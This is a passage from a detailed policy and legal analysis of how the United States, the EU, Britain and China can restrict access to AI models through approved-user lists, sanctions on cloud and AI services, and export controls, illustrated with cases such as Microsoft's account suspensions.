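Two weeks earlier, though, Anthropic had declined to pause Fable 5 and received an export order within hours, despite early government testing of the model. Officials seem to have cared about whether a company would hold back a model when they asked, as OpenAI did. HSF Kramer, a law firm, concludes that the threat of sudden export controls makes it very risky for a developer to stay out of the review.

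The arrangement also restricts sales that an export order could not. Lutnick's June order legally barred only foreign persons, while OpenAI's preview deliberately excluded nearly every American customer. Commerce could not have used its export powers to stop an American company from selling to an American citizen at home, but officials got that result by asking. They would have less leverage if providers could verify nationality, because a developer could then obey an export order and keep its domestic business.

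The pressure has limits. OpenAI criticised the process on the day it complied, writing that it should not become "the long-term default", and still got its general release in under two weeks. The government's legal position is also weak, and a developer that sued might win. But a company about to launch a product worth billions is unlikely to want to sue, and a request gives a court no order to review. Commentators on both left and right call the result de facto licensing, though it lacks the application process and formal decision of an ordinary licence.

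### The case for lists

Governments can set up and change lists of approved users quickly. Officials and OpenAI agreed on theirs in days, and widening it took no rulemaking, whereas BIS needed 18 months to repeal a rule it had already stopped enforcing. Lists are also a better way to sort users than nationality. A government can ask each of 100 named organisations how it protects its accounts, which it cannot do with millions of anonymous subscribers.

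The main argument for lists of approved users is that they give defenders a head start. A model that finds software flaws helps whoever uses it first, and software companies need time to write repairs and get customers to install them. The count of 10,000 flaws is Anthropic's own, and finding a flaw does not fix it, but the same list would have been useful to attackers.

*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, announced that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before publishing it and are withholding their methods.

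### Objections

A head start helps only the defenders on the list. Trump's order tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate, but a list of 20 companies can include few of them. A short list doesn't guarantee good vetting either, since Glasswing had only about 200 members when officials objected to the South Korean telecoms company.

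Developers also have no published standard to build towards. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the administration. Officials had said in June that the capability of Mythos was their threshold. OpenAI reported that Sol, the top version of GPT-5.6, was competitive with the April Mythos model on one test of hacking ability, but had not produced a complete working attack on Chromium or Firefox on its own. Officials could reasonably place Sol on either side of the threshold. The government has a fair reason to keep the benchmark secret, because a published test would show attackers which abilities matter and let developers train their models to pass, but that reason does not justify keeping the rules for choosing partners secret.

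Anyone officials leave off a list of approved users has nowhere to appeal. Section 5(c) of the order gives no one a right they can enforce against the government, so a developer cannot sue because a review ran past 30 days, and a utility cannot sue because a rival got the model first. The utility may never learn that officials considered it. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and court review of any restriction on a model, and perhaps to give itself the power to overrule one. It accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily.

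The same think tank, which is close to the Democrats, warns that a president could secretly approve one party's national committee for access before an election and exclude the other's, or hold back a company's model while a competitor in which his family had invested released its own. It offers no actual case of either. Commercial advantage is the more immediate worry, because the approved companies compete with the ones that are waiting. Amazon, for example, has overlapping interests. It is a large investor in Anthropic and a Glasswing launch partner, its warning set off the June order, and its Bedrock platform was one of the routes into the GPT-5.6 preview, according to Quartz (2026). Nothing public suggests that Amazon acted in bad faith, but its competitors cannot check how officials drew up the list.

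## Sanctions on cloud and software services

Unlike a list of approved users, sanctions require every company under a government's jurisdiction to refuse the users it names. The United States and the European Union have both used sanctions to cut Russian companies off from cloud software. Since November 2025 the EU has expressly banned selling them access to AI models.

### Why sanctions reach services more easily

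The June order against Anthropic rested on the doubtful idea that answering a prompt exports something. The Treasury can ban a service without relying on that idea. Executive Order 14071, which President Biden signed in April 2022, forbids Americans to supply anyone located in Russia with "any category of services" that the Treasury Secretary names, as OFAC's *Publication of Russian Harmful Foreign Activities Sanctions Regulations Determination* (2024) recounts. Officials choose a category, consult the State Department and publish a determination of a page or two.

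To block Russian customers from using Fable 5 through service sanctions, OFAC would have to show that the provider is American or sells from the United States, that the customer is in Russia, and that access to an AI model belongs to a category of services it has named.

IEEPA, the statute behind the order, requires the president to declare a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, and it covers property in which a foreigner has an interest. OFAC's regulations count services and contracts as property. In *Van Loon v. Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court in New Orleans considered OFAC's sanctions on Tornado Cash, a program that disguises the origin of cryptocurrency. The court held that the parts of the program that nobody could change or control anymore were not property. A served model is a much easier case for the government, since a company controls it and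 sells it under contract, while published weights look more like the parts of Tornado Cash that nobody could control.

Sanctions would also have been an awkward tool for what officials wanted in June. Harvard Law Review notes that OFAC has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter, which binds one company. A ban on a category of services would have bound every American provider, which would have met the complaint that Commerce singled out Anthropic but would not have helped officials worried about a single model. Barring every foreign national would also have required an emergency that covered France and Canada along with Russia. (Trump did declare one over Canada in February 2025, to impose tariffs.) And a company could have challenged OFAC under the Administrative Procedure Act, while ECRA largely bars such challenges to Commerce.

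### Whether a model's answers are "informational materials"

IEEPA does not let the president regulate trade in information or informational materials, "regardless of format or medium of transmission". Congress added this exemption, known as the Berman Amendment, in 1988 and widened it in 1994. The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs and news wire feeds. OFAC (2024) acknowledged the exemption when it explained its ban on IT services to Russia.

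A model's answers arguably qualify because they are text and the customer pays for the information in them. Legion LegalTech made this argument in its suit against the June order. The best support for it comes from the first Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok in 2020. The Commerce Department, acting under IEEPA, forbade American companies to host the video app or distribute it through app stores. Two federal judges, in Washington and Philadelphia, blocked the ban, partly because stopping the services behind the app would indirectly stop users from exchanging films, photographs and news on it. President Biden withdrew the orders in 2021 before an appeals court ruled.

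Unlike TikTok videos, which users had already made, a model's answer does not exist until someone asks for it. In several sanctions programmes, OFAC's regulations exclude from the exemption any materials "not fully created and in existence at the date of the transactions" and any substantive alteration of existing ones. OFAC read this strictly in 2003, when it told the IEEE, an engineers' society, that editing papers by authors in Iran was a service that needed a licence. Publishers sued, and in 2004 OFAC issued a general licence for publishing.

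The closest decided case is *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011). Ali Amirnazmi, a chemical engineer in Pennsylvania, sold Iranian companies software that helped chemical producers plan their business. He argued that the software was informational material. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld his conviction and OFAC's rule about materials not yet created. A model that answers a Russian factory's questions about its production line does something quite similar to Amirnazmi's software.

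That precedent is vulnerable because the court deferred to OFAC's reading of the statute, as courts did before *Loper Bright*, and the words "fully created" appear in the regulations but not in the Berman Amendment. Still, the Supreme Court said in *Loper Bright* that earlier decisions based on deference remain good law. A judge today would probably see answering prompts as a service that produces information on request, closer to consulting than to bookselling, and would probably let OFAC ban it. A challenger's claim to the exemption would be much stronger for answers that someone had already collected and published. The exemption also does not protect exports controlled for nonproliferation or antiterrorism reasons, so a model's instructions for making a nerve agent would be a poor test case for a challenger.

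### The American ban on business software

OFAC's *Determination Pursuant to Section 1(a)(ii) of Executive Order 14071* (2024) bars Americans from selling IT consultancy and design services to anyone located in Russia. It also bars them from providing support or cloud delivery there for software used to manage a business or to design and manufacture products. The twelve types of software covered include programs for accounting and resource planning, customer records, supply chains, computer-aided design and computer-aided manufacturing. The Treasury issued the determination on 12 June 2024, and it took effect three months later. Its stated purpose was to disrupt the Russian defence industry's reliance on Western IT systems.

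BIS was preparing its own rule for the same twelve types of software. That rule controlled the export of copies, while the Treasury controlled hosted versions and support. Officials in 2024 evidently saw the two statutes as covering different things. This fits BIS's earlier cloud opinions, though it doesn't prove that Commerce could not have controlled hosted software.

In OFAC's examples, an American company may not sell a Russian company a cloud subscription for resource planning or send it a patch that fixes a bug in its design software, but it may sell one for electronic health records. Russians may keep using free, publicly available email, spreadsheet and document services. Internet access and virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, also remain lawful. OFAC protected VPNs out of concern for the free flow of information, but they also help Russian users reach services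 that block Russian internet addresses.

The determination does not mention AI. A general chatbot is not one of the twelve types of software it covers, so selling access to one does not obviously break the cloud ban. An AI assistant built into a banned customer-records program would be banned too. A model that writes software is a harder case. OFAC defines IT design services to include "writing the computer code necessary to create and/or implement a software application", and lists a contract for custom software as an example of a banned service. It excludes off-the-shelf software from that category. A provider of a coding model sells every customer the same subscription, which resembles off-the-shelf software, but the Russian customer receives custom code, so a cautious provider would refuse the sale.

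The determination excludes companies in Russia that Americans own or control, services for winding down or selling a business there, and software that Commerce would allow to go to Russia.

### The European ban on AI services

The EU's ban is in Article 5n of Regulation 833/2014, its main set of trade sanctions on Russia. From June 2022 the article covered accounting, consulting and public relations. The Council of the EU, where member governments meet, added IT consultancy that October and business and design software in December 2023. It added AI in Regulation 2025/2033 of 23 October 2025 (Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board, *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2033*, 2025). Crowell & Moring's *EU Adopts 19th Sanctions Package Against Russia* (2025) lists the new bans as covering satellite services, AI services, and high-performance and quantum computing. They applied from 25 November 2025.

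Article 5n(1)(g) defines the AI services as "access to models or to platforms for their training, fine-tuning and inference". The European Commission explained this definition in January 2026 in *Provision of Services* (2026), a set of answers to frequently asked questions. The ban covers providers that host a trained model for customers to use, often through an API, "without managing the model or the infrastructure". The Commission's examples are large language models, image and video generators, and models for translation, transcription and writing code. The ban also covers platforms on which a customer trains a model, adapts one with its own data, or uploads one and runs it.

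A separate point, 5n(1)(h), bans renting out the hardware, including graphics processors (GPUs, the chips used for most AI work) and time on supercomputers. A Russian company that downloads an open-weight model therefore can't rent a European GPU to run it on. The ban on IT consultancy generally doesn't cover ordinary cloud storage and servers, though the EU forbids hosting the business software on its list.

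These bans have no threshold, unlike the Diffusion Rule, Trump's voluntary framework and BIS's November 2026 rule. The Council banned access even to small translation models and single rented GPUs, so officials don't have to define which models are dangerous. This also shows that the aim differs from that of the June order, since a translation model is not a weapon. The EU wants to weaken Russia's economy and technology in general.

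| | US determination of June 2024 | EU bans on AI and computing services |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Services | IT consultancy and design; support and cloud delivery for twelve types of business software | Access to hosted models and AI platforms; GPU, supercomputer and quantum computing |
| Customers | Anyone located in Russia | The Russian government, and companies and bodies established in Russia |
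| Private individuals in Russia | Covered, but most consumer software is outside the ban | Not covered |
| A Russian company's subsidiary abroad | May buy, unless the service goes on to Russia | May buy, unless the parent in Russia benefits |
| Western-owned companies in Russia | Excluded from the ban if Americans own or control them | Need a licence, which a member state may grant |

The Council's approach does not restrict the people whom the June order hit hardest. A Russian student may use a French chatbot from Moscow, and a Russian citizen who works for a company in Lyon is not affected. The American test of location differs in some cases. The law firm Troutman Pepper describes later OFAC guidance that bars an American company from providing the banned services to staff in Russia who work for its own subsidiary in a third country.

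Companies based in the EU must obey the bans wherever their customer pays from, and citizens of EU countries must obey them wherever they live. According to the *Provision of Services* answers, a European company that served Russian clients through a subsidiary in a third country could also be breaking the bans. The bans don't cover an American provider selling from Virginia to Moscow unless some of the business takes place in the EU. OpenAI and Anthropic had already left Russia off their lists of supported countries, so the bans probably removed little access to the best models. They mattered more for European cloud companies, developers such as Mistral in Paris, and anyone renting out GPUs.

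The exceptions are narrow, and for AI services nearly all of them require a company to apply to its national authority first. The grounds for applying include humanitarian work, civil society groups that promote democracy in Russia, systems critical to health or safety, civil nuclear projects, and work by Russian nationals on international open-source projects. Authorities must judge each request separately and can't issue a general permit for a whole type of business. A French permit does not cover services the same company provides from Ireland. The exemption for public health emergencies, which lets engineers and satellite companies act without applying first, does not extend to AI.

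Suppliers also need permission to provide the Russian government with any service that is not on the Council's list of banned services. As first written, this rule covered even water and electricity for Russian embassies in Europe. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (April 2026) drops the requirement for services an embassy strictly needs. It keeps the bans on listed services, so a Russian embassy in Berlin can have electricity without a permit but cannot subscribe to a European AI model.

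From 25 May 2026, the same regulation bans managed security services, in which an outside firm takes over part of a customer's cyber defence. The Council banned them because it considered that they add to Russia's technological capabilities. Anthropic was then giving its April model to defenders in allied countries while the EU was withdrawing human defenders from Russian companies, so both were rationing cyber defence. The Council also extended the bans on AI, computing and satellite services to Belarusian entities, as Hughes Hubbard's *EU Adopts 19th Sanctions Package Against Russia and Additional Belarus Sanctions Package* (2025) notes. The Council eased the restrictions slightly in July 2026. Its *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 833/2014* (2026) adjusts the exceptions so that suppliers can keep internet infrastructure running for the Russian public.

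### When Microsoft cut customers off

Amsterdam Trade Bank was a Dutch subsidiary of Alfa-Bank, Russia's largest private bank. On 6 April 2022 the United States froze the assets of Alfa-Bank and its subsidiaries. The EU had not sanctioned the Amsterdam bank, which the Dutch central bank supervised, but American and British sanctions led its suppliers to leave, including Microsoft, which ran its email. A Dutch court declared the bank bankrupt on 22 April. The bank said it had enough money but could no longer operate because its business partners had cut ties. The bankruptcy trustees reportedly had to go to court in Amsterdam to make Microsoft give them access to the bank's email.

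The Amsterdam Trade Bank case shows that a provider may apply American sanctions to a European company in Europe, and that the customer can lose access to its own records as a result. It is weaker evidence that a cloud company can make a bank fail, though people often cite it as proof. Other banks and payment firms dropped the bank in the same fortnight, and a bank that can't make payments will fail even if its email works.

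The second case concerned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In February 2025 Trump issued an order under IEEPA against the court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, and put Khan on the sanctions list. Americans could no longer provide him with services. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft said it had been in contact with the court throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection" of Khan, and that it never stopped serving the court itself. It is unclear from this statement whether Microsoft or the court closed his account. The account appears to have stayed closed, because Khan remained on the list. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package, one of several European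 moves away from American providers.

American courts have narrowed that order, but only for Americans. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine barred the government from enforcing it against two human rights advocates who had worked with the prosecutor's office, because it probably restricted more of their speech than the First Amendment allows. The services they wanted to provide, including legal advice, consisted of speech. A provider of AI models could try the same argument, but it would first have to persuade a judge that its model's answers are its own speech.

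On 22 July 2025, Microsoft suspended the email and Teams accounts of Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner about 49 per cent owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. The EU had put Nayara on its sanctions list four days earlier. The United States had not sanctioned Nayara, and India does not recognise sanctions that other countries impose on their own. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, saying that Microsoft was withholding Nayara's own data and tools it had fully paid for, and moved its email to Rediff, an Indian provider. Microsoft restored the service by 30 July and said it was in talks with the EU about keeping Nayara connected.

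Nayara was still on the EU's list when Microsoft restored its email. Either Microsoft had gone further than the law required or, once an Indian judge was about to hear the case, it found a reading of the law that allowed the service. Microsoft had reason to be careful, because a provider can be penalized for serving a sanctioned customer, while a customer who loses service wrongly usually has a small claim or none. EU law adds to this imbalance by protecting compliant companies from claims. In April 2026 the Council of the European Union extended that protection to claims from suppliers in most other countries who sell banned goods or services to Russia. A European cloud company that drops such a reseller in Kazakhstan need not pay it damages in an EU court, but the reseller can still sue at home, as Nayara did.

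### What the bans changed in Russia

Good measurements are scarce, and most concern ordinary software. Unlicensed software was already common in Russia. BSA, the software industry's trade group, estimated that it made up 62 per cent of the software on Russian computers in 2017. In June 2022, three months after Microsoft stopped new sales in Russia, the newspaper Kommersant reported that searches for pirated Microsoft products had risen by between 80 and 250 per cent. Searches are a weak measure because they count people looking for a copy, not people using one, but they do point to the easiest response to a ban on sales, which is to keep using the old copy or find a free one.

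Piracy cannot replace a service that runs on the provider's machines. In March 2024 Softline, a large Moscow reseller, told customers that Microsoft was about to suspend more than 50 cloud products, including its Power BI analysis tool, because of EU sanctions. Companies that had kept their data in Power BI had to move it. Companies with an installed copy of a design program, by contrast, lost updates and support but could keep using it.

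Russian software firms benefited when Western providers left. Astra, which makes a Russian operating system, went public in October 2023, and 1C, long the leading supplier of accounting software in Russia, took over customers from the German company SAP. It is hard to say how much of this the sanctions caused. In March 2022 President Putin ordered operators of critical infrastructure to stop using foreign software by 2025, so some of them would have had to switch even if Western providers had stayed. Many Western firms also left before any law required it. No one has separated these effects from those of the bans, and the ban on AI services is too recent for there to be much evidence about it.

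Some of the best figures on leaks come from cases against providers. These cases predate both bans and concern older American sanctions, but the weaknesses are the same:

- In 2021 SAP agreed to pay more than $8 million to settle American charges over Iran. About 2,360 users there had reached SAP's American cloud services, and SAP and its partners had sent software and updates to Iranian users more than 20,000 times. Many of the sales went through resellers in third countries, and SAP had not been blocking Iranian internet addresses.
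- In 2023 Microsoft agreed to pay about $3.3 million over sales to customers in Cuba, Iran, Syria and Russia, including Crimea. OFAC counted 1,339 apparent violations between 2012 and 2019. Microsoft sold through distributors and often did not know who the final customer was. After its checks had rejected one Russian construction company, employees of Microsoft's Russian subsidiary got an order through under another name.

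These penalties were tiny relative to the size of the two companies. The numbers also cover only the violations investigators found, at firms that voluntarily disclosed them. They still show that sanctioned users kept getting hosted services for years from providers with large compliance departments.

### How far the precedents fit served models

The EU has already settled the legal question that caused Commerce so much trouble by listing access to a hosted model as a service. A European provider that sells this access to a Moscow company breaks the law regardless of what the company receives. OFAC could probably do the same for Russia by naming a new category of services under Executive Order 14071, subject to the Berman Amendment. China would be harder because the existing order is limited to people in Russia. OFAC would need a declared national emergency and an order that cover Chinese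 companies' use of services in general.

The rules on foreign subsidiaries fit AI models badly. OFAC allows an American company to deliver building-design software over the cloud to a Russian company's subsidiary in a third country, provided the software does not go on to the parent. That condition is workable for design software because staff in Moscow would need their own accounts, which the provider might notice. But a subsidiary in Dubai could email an AI model's answers to Moscow, and the provider would see only the questions from Dubai. Under the *Provision of Services* answers, the test is whether the parent benefits from the service. The Commission contrasts legal advice on a car lease for local staff, which probably benefits only the subsidiary, with advice on restructuring the whole group. An AI provider would have to read the subsidiary's prompts to make the same judgement.

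Customers also depend on AI models differently than on services such as email. Nayara's email held years of its own records, so losing it for a week was serious enough to sue over. A customer of an AI model typically keeps its data and software, and can send the same prompts to another provider by changing a few lines of code. The harm from a ban therefore depends on how much better the banned model is than the next one available. Russian companies can download open-weight models for free, a fallback they lacked for some business software. T-Bank, a Russian online bank, built its T-Pro models on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The EU's ban on renting GPUs makes such models slightly harder to run, but not for companies with their own chips.

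Sanctions work best on customers who have something to lose by hiding. A refinery or a bank signs contracts in its own name, so its suppliers can look it up. Hackers don't use their own names, so suppliers can't identify them this way. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI reported closing accounts that belonged to Forest Blizzard, a hacking group in Russian military intelligence, which had used OpenAI's models to research satellite communications and radar. OpenAI did not offer its service in Russia at the time. A sanction would have given prosecutors another charge, but OpenAI would still have had to find the accounts.

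## Export-control powers over model access in Europe, the United Kingdom and China

A government needs powers over exports to stop its own developer from serving foreigners in general, as Washington did in June, because sanctions target particular hostile countries or people. If French officials learned that a new Mistral model could write working attack code and wanted to keep it from an engineer in Nairobi who had done nothing wrong, EU export law would give them little power to do so. Chinese law would let officials in Beijing impose such a restriction on a Chinese developer almost at once, but in October 2026 Beijing proposed leaving most served models uncontrolled.

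### The list that Western governments share

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that includes the United States, Britain, Japan, India, Russia and most EU members, but not China. Since 1996 it has kept a common list of arms and dual-use items, which have both civil and military uses. Members agree on entries by consensus, then write them into their own laws and make their own licensing decisions.

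The list covers goods, software and technology, and members apply it to emailed blueprints as well as physical shipments. It has no category for access to a service and no entry for general-purpose AI models. The nearest entry, added in 2013, covers software "specially designed" to generate or deliver intrusion software. A purpose-built hacking tool fits that description, but a model that people use mostly for ordinary programming is hard to fit under it, even if the model also hacks well, because nobody designed it specially for hacking.

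Adding access to the list would require the consent of Russia, one of the countries the June order was meant to shut out. For other technologies, some members have avoided needing that consent by using their national lists. In 2023 and 2024, Spain, France, Britain and the United States each added quantum computers to theirs, with nearly the same specifications. They could do the same for AI models, but they would first have to agree that letting someone use a model is a kind of export, and US agencies have given conflicting answers on that question. In the meantime, a customer banned by one country can buy from a provider in another; Lutnick's order, for example, placed no duty on France's Mistral.

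### What the EU's Dual-Use Regulation covers

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), usually called the Dual-Use Regulation, requires an authorisation to export listed dual-use items from the EU. Exporting includes sending software or technology abroad electronically and making it available in electronic form to people outside the EU.

An engineer in Nairobi can use Mistral's model online without ever receiving a copy. A lawyer for the French government could argue that Mistral has therefore made the software available to her under the EU Dual-Use Regulation, whose wording is broader than the American definition of a release. Mistral's lawyer would reply that making software available in electronic form means putting a file where she can download it. That is the more natural reading, but the Regulation doesn't settle the matter because it has no rule for software that customers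 use online. One of its recitals calls for a common interpretation of transmissions to a cloud, but this bears more on where a file is stored than on who may run it.

Even if the government won that argument, Mistral would need an authorisation only if its model were a controlled item. The EU's common list follows Wassenaar's, which does not include general-purpose models, so officials would have to use the catch-all clause or a national list.

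The catch-all clause works much like an is-informed letter. A licensing authority tells an exporter that an unlisted item may be intended for certain uses, and the exporter then needs an authorisation. These uses are narrow and include weapons of mass destruction and, in countries under an arms embargo, military end-use, which the Regulation defines as building an item into weapons or using it to make or maintain them. A Russian intelligence officer's use of a model to write phishing emails fits neither category. Another clause covers unlisted surveillance tools that might serve repression, but only if they were specially designed for covert surveillance.

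National lists are more flexible. A member state can control unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights, and once it has published its list, other member states can apply the entry to their own exporters. In 2023 the Netherlands used this power to control advanced chip-making machines, in practice only those made by ASML. A few months later it partly revoked an existing ASML licence, which affected a small number of customers in China. France could similarly write an entry that covered little besides Mistral's newest model. France would still need the argument about "making available" to reach customers who only use the model online, and the entry would not affect customers in Germany, because the Regulation treats only sales outside the EU as exports.

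The rules on technical assistance come closer to describing what a model does. Hughes Hubbard's *The New EU Dual-Use Regulation Enters into Force* quotes the definition, which covers support for development, testing or maintenance "or any other technical service" and includes instruction or advice, whether or not it is given electronically. An engineer in Paris who explained over the internet how to repair a machine tool would be providing technical assistance, and a court might well say the same of a company whose model gave the explanation. But the authorisation requirement applies only when the help relates to a listed item that may be intended for one of the catch-all uses. Member states can extend it to unlisted items, but not to harmless uses. The French government could therefore use these rules to stop Mistral from helping a missile programme, but not to stop it from helping Kenyan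 software developers.

### A German power over single companies

Germany has a power that does not depend on most of these definitions. Section 6 of its Foreign Trade and Payments Act lets the government restrict a particular transaction or activity with a foreign country by issuing an order to one company, if this is needed to avert a danger to Germany's essential security interests. The Act covers trade in services, so officials would not have to show that a model or anything else had left the country. The order lapses after six months unless the government turns the restriction into a regulation.

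The German government used section 6 in April 2022 to put Gazprom's German subsidiary under a trustee. That case concerned control of a company, so it is only a partial precedent for stopping a service. An AI provider could object that trade policy belongs to the EU, and the government would answer that the EU treaties leave national security to member states. The provider might eventually win, but a six-month order would be a long interruption in the AI industry.

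The EU has a clearer power over models served inside the EU. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict a general-purpose model or withdraw it from the EU market, and can fine a provider that refuses. This would not affect users outside the EU, such as an engineer in Nairobi.

### Britain's test of location

British controls rest on the Export Control Act 2002 and the Export Control Order 2008. Britain also kept the EU's 2009 dual-use regulation, as Global Sanctions' *Export controls* sets out. In Northern Ireland, however, the newer EU Regulation applies directly, as the government confirmed in *NTE 2021/12* (2021), a notice to exporters. A provider in Belfast would therefore have to read both sets of rules.

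The official UK guidance on cloud services, *Export of technology*, bases the controls on where people are. Nationality matters only for British persons overseas. Controlled technology is transferred when someone abroad gets access to it, even if the file stays on a server in Britain. According to Fieldfisher's *Updated UK guidance on export controls*, a company may upload controlled technology to cloud storage without a licence, but needs one if an employee opens the file while abroad, even without showing it to anyone. It also needs a licence to show controlled technology to overseas viewers in an online presentation.

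If a British minister had written the June order on these principles, a French engineer in a London office would have kept her access, while a British colleague on holiday in Lyon would have lost his. An American provider could have complied with that version more easily, because it can estimate a customer's location, though imperfectly, from an internet address.

The guidance concerns information that someone overseas can open or see. A customer using a model on the provider's servers sees only its answers, so a British provider would need a licence only for answers that contained controlled technology. This is roughly the position BIS took in its 2014 opinion on online software.

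British ministers could go further without a new Act of Parliament. The 2002 Act lets them control technical assistance to people abroad, which it defines as services that can be used in connection with developing, producing or using any goods or technology. Access to a coding model easily fits that definition. So far ministers have used the power mainly against help with weapons of mass destruction. To extend it to models, they would have to make an order and put it before Parliament, and the order would bind every provider that met its description. The Act also protects people who make information generally available to the public, unless a restriction is necessary. That protection would help developers who publish model weights more than those who sell access to a model.

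British ministers can act faster against a single exporter through end-use controls. Since May 2022 they have been able to tell a company that an unlisted item may be going to the armed forces, police or security services of a country on a list that includes China. The British control can depend on who will use the item, so it suits a general-purpose model much better than the EU's clause, which depends on what the item is for. A minister could try to use this power to stop a developer from serving a Chinese police department, but the developer could object that the department had received no software or technology.

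Ministers might also use the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets them block a deal that gives someone the right to use a sensitive asset, including software and know-how. In July 2022 they used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company. A foreign company that licensed a whole model would be in a similar position. It is unclear whether an ordinary API subscription gives the customer the use of an "asset" in this sense, and officials could hardly review subscriptions one at a time.

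### China's power over services

China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, applies to goods, technologies and services connected with national security. It covers transfers out of China. It also applies when Chinese citizens and companies provide controlled items to foreigners, a rule similar to the American one on deemed exports.

Under the law's own catch-all, a company must apply for a licence if officials notify it that an unlisted item or service may endanger "national security and interests". That ground is far wider than the military-intelligence risk that Lutnick had to cite. So if Beijing wanted DeepSeek to stop serving foreigners, it could send the company a notice, and nobody would have to decide whether an answer is technology. With approval from the State Council, China's cabinet, officials can also put a whole category of items under temporary control for up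 to two years. A company that is refused a licence can ask for an administrative review, but the result is final by law, so the company cannot then go to court.

Beijing uses the law against named targets. In April 2026 it barred exports of dual-use items to seven EU entities, including the Belgian arms maker FN Herstal. The ban also forbids organisations and individuals outside China from passing Chinese-origin dual-use items to these entities, according to the commerce ministry (MOFCOM, 2026). Beijing is not known to have used the law against a Chinese company's own AI service.

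China keeps a separate catalogue of technologies whose export it bans or restricts. The restricted list is much longer than the banned one, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translates the catalogue. The commerce ministry, 商务部 (2025), explained when it last revised the catalogue that exporters need a licence for restricted technologies but only have to register the contract for technologies outside the catalogue.

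China added AI to its catalogue of restricted technology exports in August 2020, including speech-recognition interfaces and technology for recommending content to users from their data. Washington was then pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, and the new entry meant that ByteDance needed Beijing's permission to include its recommendation algorithm in a sale.

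### The October 2026 draft

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published draft rules that would add 40 technologies in AI and other fields to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. The draft leaves out foreign use of Chinese models over the internet. A commerce ministry spokesperson explained to the state news agency Xinhua that the test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside (谢 and 黄, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*).

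This resembles the reasoning in BIS's old cloud opinions, and it suits Chinese companies that are winning foreign customers on price. It also keeps the weights, and foreigners' prompts, on machines that Beijing can reach.

In July, Chinese officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that the talks included models the companies had not yet released. Officials also worried about Chinese technology falling under Western ownership, according to a Financial Times report relayed in TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). The October draft addresses the concern about ownership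 but leaves out the limits on access.

According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in the magazine Nanfengchuang, a language model's core technology would need a licence if the model took at least 10^26 operations to train, had at least two trillion parameters (the learned numbers), or ranked in the world's top ten for capability. The training threshold is the same as in BIS's abandoned Diffusion Rule. The ranking condition is harder to plan around, because a model can enter or leave the top ten without changing. A model trained on "important data", a protected class in Chinese data law, would also need a licence, whatever its size.

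Developers who publish their weights would avoid most of these controls. The draft excludes technology already in the public domain, and new open releases would get automatic licences. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max both exceed two trillion parameters, but 荣 expects their open versions to be largely unaffected. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also that large but is closed, so installing it on a customer's servers in Riyadh would require a licence. American export law also treats published weights more lightly than unpublished ones.

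The ministry's reassurance about API access covers models in the restricted class. The draft also has a banned class, which includes models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese law. The spokesperson did not say whether foreigners could use those models through an API. The test of whether technology leaves China suggests that they could, but a cautious company would ask first.

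Another gap concerns hacking, the danger that prompted the American order. The draft bans the export of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restricts the export of AI-assisted techniques for finding software flaws. The ministry explained that foreign attackers might use such tools against critical infrastructure. But products made with the listed technologies fall outside the controls, according to 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). By that account, attack code that a foreigner obtained through a Chinese API would not count as controlled technology. To prevent this, Beijing would have to rely on the provider's safeguards or on a notice under the Export Control Law.

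The rules for data centres abroad could overlap with BIS's November rule. A Chinese laboratory that installs a restricted closed model in a rented data centre in Kuala Lumpur would be moving weights out of China, so it would need a Chinese licence in addition to any American licence the operator needs. Automatic licences would cover lower-risk arrangements, such as a company's own cloud abroad, but a rented site may not qualify.

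Until the catalogue takes effect, exporters must register covered transfers before making them. The announcement, 商务部's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026), lists sales of the technology, licences for use abroad and changes that put its owner under foreign control. The ministry may add other situations by notice, so it could require companies to register API sales without another round of public comment. Registration does not amount to permission, though. DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered and then published models and licensed them abroad, according to 玉渊谭天's *中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster. Public comments closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final version.

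The clause on foreign control follows the case of Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents. According to 荣, Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and Meta announced in December that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. In April 2026 China's foreign-investment security review office prohibited the purchase without using export controls, and by August Manus had given it up. Officials also have an express legal basis for restricting foreign travel by Chinese nationals in cases involving technology exports, according to CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026).

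### Foreign models inside China

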